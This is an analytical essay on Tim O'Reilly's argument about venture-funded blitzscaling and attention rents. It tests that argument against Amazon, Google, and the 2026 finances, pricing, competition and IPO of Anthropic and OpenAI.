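### What happened at Amazon and Google

The evidence for this change comes from older internet companies. In *Algorithmic attention rents*, O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato argue that large platforms can collect rent by controlling users' attention. A search on Amazon finds more products than anyone could inspect, so shoppers rely on the order in which Amazon lists them. Amazon once put the products that did best on price, ratings and popularity at the top. When it sells those places to advertisers, merchants have to pay for a position they used to earn, and they pass some of the cost on to shoppers.

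In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (2024), Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato argue that people who depend on a platform's ranking may keep clicking on worse products when the platform puts them first. This is their reply to the usual objection that a shopper who gets bad results can go to another site. To notice that the results had become worse, shoppers would have to compare products themselves, which the ranking was supposed to save them from doing.

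The group's research on Amazon, which includes the working paper *Behind the Clicks* (Rock, Strauss and colleagues, 2023), used Amazon's own unpaid ranking as a measure of quality. O'Reilly and colleagues report that the most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17 percent more expensive and that Amazon's algorithm ranked them 33 percent lower. This suggests that a prominent position attracts clicks even when the product is a worse match. Some of the more expensive products may have been better in ways the algorithm missed, so shoppers didn't necessarily overpay by 17 percent.

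O'Reilly and colleagues also point out that in late 2023 Amazon's online sales were growing by 9 percent a year, its revenue from seller services by 20 percent, and its advertising revenue by 27 percent. Amazon replied that the researchers had overstated what their limited data could show, that it labels its advertisements clearly, and that independent merchants' sales were growing faster than its own. The faster growth in merchants' sales could explain some of the growth in fees, but not why shoppers click on lower-ranked products.

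O'Reilly reported in a 2019 essay on antitrust for O'Reilly Media that in 2004 Google earned about as much from advertisements on other companies' websites as from those on its own. By 2018, its own sites brought in 82 percent of its advertising revenue. Meanwhile, Google had made the advertisements above its search results larger and harder to tell apart from unpaid results. Studies found that the chance of a click on the first unpaid result fell from over 40 percent in 2010 to under 20 percent in 2014.

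The 82 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If Google's advertising revenue rose from $100 to $1,000 while the share from other companies' sites fell from 50 to 18 percent, revenue from those sites would still grow from $50 to $180. Google's own sites also include YouTube, which it bought after 2004. O'Reilly acknowledges that many of Google's changes, such as answering simple questions directly on the results page, were useful to searchers.

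Those direct answers are the closest parallel to AI, since a chatbot can also use what other people have written without sending readers to their websites. The parallel with advertising is less certain, because a company funded by subscriptions has less reason to sell the top place in an answer. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato also developed their theory for advertising, though they believe it is relevant to other business models.

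### Missing mechanisms

O'Reilly returned to the theme of central planning in a later essay, *AI and the Next Economy*, published by O'Reilly Media. He sees "echoes" of it in America's large closed models, huge data centers and concentrated cloud market. He again says that investors are choosing winners before companies have found products that people will buy at a price that covers the cost. (The printed sentence has people paying "less than the cost of production", the reverse of what he clearly means.) He compares today's AI developers to Netscape, which hoped to replace Microsoft as the gatekeeper of computing and lost to companies that built on the open web.

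In the essay, O'Reilly also asks who will have the money to buy what AI produces if it replaces a large share of paid work. This problem would arise even if hundreds of small companies had developed the technology without blitzscaling.

By 2026 he was calling for "missing mechanisms", the rules and tools that let people earn a living from a new technology. He borrows the idea from mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and works out rules that would lead self-interested people to it. In *Reclaiming our Freedom in the AI Era* (2026), a speech for a programming conference in Ireland, he gives the example of YouTube's Content ID. Music companies had been suing YouTube and demanding that it take down videos that used their songs. Content ID identifies the music and lets its owner share in the advertising money instead.

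He and Strauss run the AI Disclosures Project, which is trying to build some of these mechanisms. Its *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* lists four. The project has launched an effort to write open specifications for AI memory, so that users could move what one company's assistant has learned about them to another's. It is also working on a marketplace that would pay people for instructions that make AI agents better at a task, and it has a prototype that lets agents find and message each other without a central registry. The fourth mechanism, a registry that would choose information sources for agents by how much those sources improve the work, is still a concept note.

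In *Human-Pilled* (2026), O'Reilly complains that AI companies' economists study job losses but not new ways for people to earn money. He describes an engineering manager at O'Reilly Media who wanted to hire another person. An AI agent agreed, but when the company's technology chief told it to consult O'Reilly's own library, it advised against hiring and recommended finding out why the team had so much repetitive work.

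The story helps sell that library, but O'Reilly also says the model could already draw on much of the books' content, because AI companies had "more or less pirated" them. If so, other users might get the same advice by naming the right book in their request, without paying its publisher.

O'Reilly's harshest reported attack on blitzscaling comes from a lecture at Johns Hopkins University, *What Happened to Silicon Valley?* (2026). According to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *科技教父蒂姆·奧雷利示警 矽谷正從價值創造轉向價值萃取* (2026), he called the strategy morally bankrupt because it defines winning as taking value instead of creating it. He also compared training AI on copyrighted work to the enclosure of common land. "Morally bankrupt" is translated from a Chinese summary, so it may not match his exact words. If it is accurate, he has hardened his position since 2019, when he thought blitzscaling was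 a good strategy for Airbnb.

### What his proposals would change

Most of O'Reilly's proposals are meant to limit extraction. In 2024 he wanted AI companies to disclose the measures they use to run their businesses, so that outsiders could see when the companies began favoring themselves over their users. Someone would still have to stop the extraction once it was detected. Disclosure could also expose subsidized prices if it included the cost of answering a request, although O'Reilly doesn't specifically ask for that.

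Portable memory would limit extraction more directly. Suppose a customer would spend $60 worth of time teaching a new AI assistant about their work. Their current provider can charge almost $60 more than a competitor before it makes sense to leave. If moving the assistant's memory to the competitor cuts the cost of switching to $10, the provider can overcharge by only about $10. Dominating the market would then be worth less, so investors would have less reason to subsidize prices. But a new developer would still need enough money to train a competitive model.

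Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would mainly affect prices. O'Reilly hopes that cheap ones will turn inference into a commodity. Companies running the same model would have to compete on price, which would limit what the leading developers could charge for similar models. This competition wouldn't stop a well-funded developer from charging less than its costs to drive those companies out of the market.

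He offers much less on funding, even though his main complaint in the 2024 essay is that investors choose the winners. He suggests that governments consider lowering taxes on labor and raising them on capital gains, because AI may leave them with less wage income to tax. This would also reduce what early investors make when they sell their shares, but probably not enough to change their behavior. In the ride-hailing example, they gained $1.4 billion on a $1 billion investment, so raising the tax rate by 10 percentage points would cost them $140 million. Indie.vc, which he promoted in 2019, would be little help to a company that needs billions of dollars to train a large model.

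## Whether AI companies have followed Uber's course

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, so outsiders can now check O'Reilly's comparison against detailed figures for one AI developer. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from leaked accounts and people who have talked to reporters.

### Prices and costs

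A hypothetical AI company can illustrate how to judge whether a flat-rate plan is subsidized. The company has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $200 million in all. Nine million are light users who cost $5 each to serve. The other million run the model for hours a day and cost $55 each. Inference costs total $100 million, which leaves a gross margin of 50 percent on subscriptions. But the company also spends $150 million a month training its next model and $30 million on overhead, so it loses $80 million a month.

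The heavy users in this example pay far less than it costs to serve them, but the light users make up the difference, so investors aren't subsidizing the plan. An average new subscriber adds $10 a month to gross profit. With 18 million subscribers, the company would break even, as long as its training bill stayed the same. By contrast, a company that sells a $15 ride for $10 loses another $5 with every ride, no matter how many it sells.

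Anthropic's accounts for 2026 look more like the invented company's than like Uber's. The table uses figures from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic*, by the research firm Sacra, and in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, by Strauss and O'Reilly (2026). The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue left after compute | Operating result |
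|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | 28% | −$1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | about $5.6 billion | 52% | +$974 million |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 42% | −$567 million |

The compute figures include more than the computing used to answer customers' requests, so, as Sacra warns, they don't give a gross margin. But Anthropic took in $1.72 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, so its gross margin would have been about 42 percent if all that computing had served customers and it had no other direct costs. The margin could be lower only if its other direct costs, such as whatever it pays the cloud companies that resell Claude, were larger than its spending on training and other internal computing. PitchBook (2026), which made its estimate before the accounts came out, put the second-quarter gross margin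 at about 44 percent.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar contracts, mostly loans that turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed these investors became worth more. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company, so this part of the loss is not evidence of blitzscaling.

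An average can still include products that lose money. Claude's individual plans cost $20, $100 or $200 a month, and subscriptions brought in 21 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Developers who pay by use are billed per token (a small piece of text), at $20 per million tokens written by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model. If the $20 plan allowed 10 million such tokens a month, a subscriber who used them all would get $200 worth at that price. Anthropic would lose money on that subscriber if the tokens cost more than $2 per million to produce, but the prospectus doesn't give a cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to require this figure, much as it requires oil producers to report their average cost per barrel. O'Reilly's 2024 proposals didn't include this disclosure.

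The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The company therefore can't have spent much of its investors' money on winning customers. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of 2026, whereas Uber was losing billions of dollars a year before it went public.

OpenAI looks more like Uber. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, summarizes OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, which put revenue at $13.1 billion and the operating loss at $20.9 billion. OpenAI lost another $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80 percent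 more than it planned at the start of the year.

These totals don't separate inference from training, but OpenAI clearly gives away much of its service. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and OpenAI announced on December 2 that 100 million people were paying for it, so roughly nine in ten users pay nothing. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or a little over $3 per free user. If a free user costs more than that to serve, paying customers or investors cover the rest.

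Defenders of the AI companies can say that training is an investment, like the Tesla factories O'Reilly approves of, but models go out of date quickly. The invented company above could stop training and make $70 million a month, but only until its subscribers left for a better model. If it has to train a new model every few months to keep them, training is a regular cost of staying in business, and the company's prices don't cover it. OpenAI may well be in this position. Investors would then be subsidizing its customers in a broader sense, even if each paid answer earns more than it costs to produce.

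### Whether investors' money has decided the winner

In 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue. 虎嗅网 reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's. Lyft never made a comparable gain on Uber. Investors have also become less enthusiastic about OpenAI, which cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

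So the early favorite's money didn't settle the contest. O'Reilly could fairly reply that only companies that can raise tens of billions of dollars are able to compete. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 alone, in a round led by four investment firms.

The market can also be measured by usage rather than revenue. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed in the week ending August 18, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Cheap models tend to rank higher by tokens than by revenue.

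Business customers can switch between AI developers fairly easily. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. The headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) includes a similar point about Anthropic: "Its customers can walk at any time." On September 30, 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It owed $69.8 billion, mostly for computing, over the following twelve months.

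Prices are falling too. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may be part of the reason. A price war can be the first stage of predatory pricing, but cheaper inference would also push prices down. Anthropic still had a 15 percent operating margin in the third quarter, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, so it could afford its cuts.

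Open-weight models add to the pressure. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies such as Fireworks run it on computers in the United States. The coding company Cursor built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. Amazon released another open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026.

A cheap open-weight model can limit what Anthropic charges, but how much depends on the cost of mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose Anthropic's model costs $1 per task, while the open-weight model costs 10 cents but fails on 20 more of every 100 tasks. The open-weight model saves $90 per 100 tasks, so it is cheaper overall if each failure costs less than $4.50 to fix. For work where mistakes are expensive, Anthropic can charge a good deal more than the open-weight price, but the difference can't exceed what the extra reliability is worth.

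The cost of computing is the biggest obstacle for new developers. Anthropic's November 2 filing listed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, half of it due before 2031. Much of this money goes to Anthropic's competitors. Google competes with Anthropic through Gemini, but it also owns part of the company and sells Claude through its cloud service. Its computing contract with Anthropic is worth about $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 81 percent of OpenAI's direct cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft.

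This makes the cloud companies safer than any of the developers, because they get paid whichever model is ahead, but it doesn't necessarily give them control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and the seven founders together have 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. That makes a "killer acquisition" by a partner harder than at an ordinary start-up.

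A crash could change this. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. This kind of market concentration wouldn't depend on subsidized prices.

Strauss and O'Reilly describe an "airline problem" that makes such a bust easier to imagine. Anthropic contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, as an airline leases planes before it has sold the seats. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 144 percent while its compute costs grew 64 percent. In the third quarter, revenue grew 47 percent, compute costs grew 77 percent, and its operating profit disappeared. If demand fell short for a year or two, Google could pay for idle computers out of its advertising income. Anthropic could also cover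 a shortfall for some time, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit on September 30. OpenAI, which expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027, is more exposed.

### Usage charges, advertisements and competition with customers

If AI companies had started recouping their losses, prices would be rising faster than costs. There is little sign of that so far. Anthropic charges two and a half times as much per token for Fable 5.1 as for Opus 5.5, but customers who don't need Fable 5.1 can use the cheaper model.

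Many customers' bills have nevertheless gone up. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900 percent on September 30, 2026. Those customers were spending about nine times as much, mainly because they were using Claude much more. An AI agent working on a large program may call the model many times for one task, so a customer's bill can grow even as the price per token falls.

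This also explains much of the move away from flat prices. Anthropic's individual plans come with usage allowances, and customers can pay for more. Its self-service plan for large organizations charges $20 per seat and bills all use at the same rates developers pay. Usage-based charges made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Heavy users who lose a generous flat rate will see this as a price rise, and in a way it is. But if the invented company limited each heavy user to $20 worth of computing, it would only stop losing money on them, without earning any economic rent.

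Anthropic also had higher costs to cover. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, which its prospectus says "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts.

Advertising fits O'Reilly's predictions better. He expected technology companies to take more from their users once growth slowed. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a full year's sales projected from recent business, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier. When the Wall Street Journal asked about this, an OpenAI spokesman said its "advertising business is scaling rapidly". 虎嗅网 reported that annualized advertising revenue had grown from $2 billion to $3 billion.

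That is still only about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and a company with losses this large is more likely to be covering costs than collecting rent. Users who dislike the ads can also switch to Claude, which Anthropic promised in a Super Bowl campaign to keep ad-free. A more serious sign would be the one O'Reilly and his colleagues looked for at Amazon, where paid results displaced better ones. If OpenAI began to recommend worse products because their makers had paid, people who rely on ChatGPT to compare products might not notice.

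O'Reilly's 2024 warning that AI developers would compete with their own customers has come true. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, was buying Anthropic's models when Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Sacra, citing a November 2026 report in Forbes, says that Spellbook then moved much of its spending to OpenAI. Spellbook had an alternative supplier, while Uber drivers often have no alternative to Uber, but it still has a new competitor with far more money. OpenAI also decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor and then reversed the decision, which it would have had less reason to do if it dominated its market.

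### Lock-in without network effects

Weak network effects may be the biggest difference between AI and ride-hailing. In ride-hailing, more riders attract more drivers, which shortens everyone's wait, but a lawyer's chatbot doesn't get noticeably better when the firm next door uses it too. This undermines one of Hoffman and Yeh's conditions for blitzscaling, that the first company to grow large should gain a lasting advantage. Without that advantage, the money investors spend to keep AI services cheap mostly benefits customers.

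O'Reilly answers that customers can find it hard to switch even without network effects. In his work on portable memory, he assumes that an assistant becomes harder to leave as it learns about its user. The AI Disclosures Project also lists a July 2026 essay by him about a model's "culture" as a kind of lock-in. A company whose staff have spent a year learning how to work with one model would lose the benefit of some of that knowledge if it switched to another.

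Agents could strengthen this effect. Anthropic now rents out the software environment in which agents run, for $0.08 per hour of active use plus token charges. A customer that has set up its instructions, tools and permissions there has more to rebuild if it leaves than one that only sends questions to a model. But Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardizes how programs offer their tools and data to AI systems, which should make at least some of that work easier to move. Spellbook's switch suggests that lock-in is still limited, even for a company that builds its product on these models.

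AI may also be able to speed up its own improvement, which has no equivalent in ride-hailing. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Its November filing added that it "may imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress caused by AI. If the developer with the best model can also improve it fastest, a small lead could grow until nobody else can catch up, and investors would have good reason to pay almost any price for that lead. OpenAI's lead in revenue didn't grow in this way in 2026, but AI may not yet have been doing enough of the research to make that a fair test.

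### What Anthropic's flotation tests

Anthropic's IPO looks like a good opportunity for the kind of early sale that Wansley and Weinstein describe. The offering price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would make about $10 billion a year in adjusted operating profit, before stock-based pay. Investors were therefore paying nearly 150 times that amount, which is what O'Reilly called supermoney.

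But the venture investors didn't sell in the offering. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced terms for 980 million shares, of which existing holders were selling only 23.6 million. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which accounts for all 23.6 million. The money from the other shares went to Anthropic, which can spend it on computers or on subsidized prices.

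Employees had an earlier chance to sell, in February 2026, before Anthropic had made an operating profit in any quarter. The company arranged for current and former staff to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. They could cash out before the business had proved itself, as O'Reilly said insiders do, although they would have made much more by waiting. Investors who bought that month at a valuation of $380 billion had roughly tripled their money on paper by November, allowing for the new shares Anthropic had issued since.

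Public buyers did worse in the first week. The shares first traded at $111.50 on November 19, and by November 24 they had fallen to $81.91, just below the offering price.

The flotation therefore shows that people will pay a great deal for an AI company's future profits, which was the easiest part of Wansley and Weinstein's argument to believe. The harder test will come when the venture investors sell. If they make money and the $895.4 billion of commitments later ruins the company, they will have profited from a business that never proved viable. Calling this venture predation would also require showing that Anthropic had been selling below cost, and its 2026 accounts suggest it was not.
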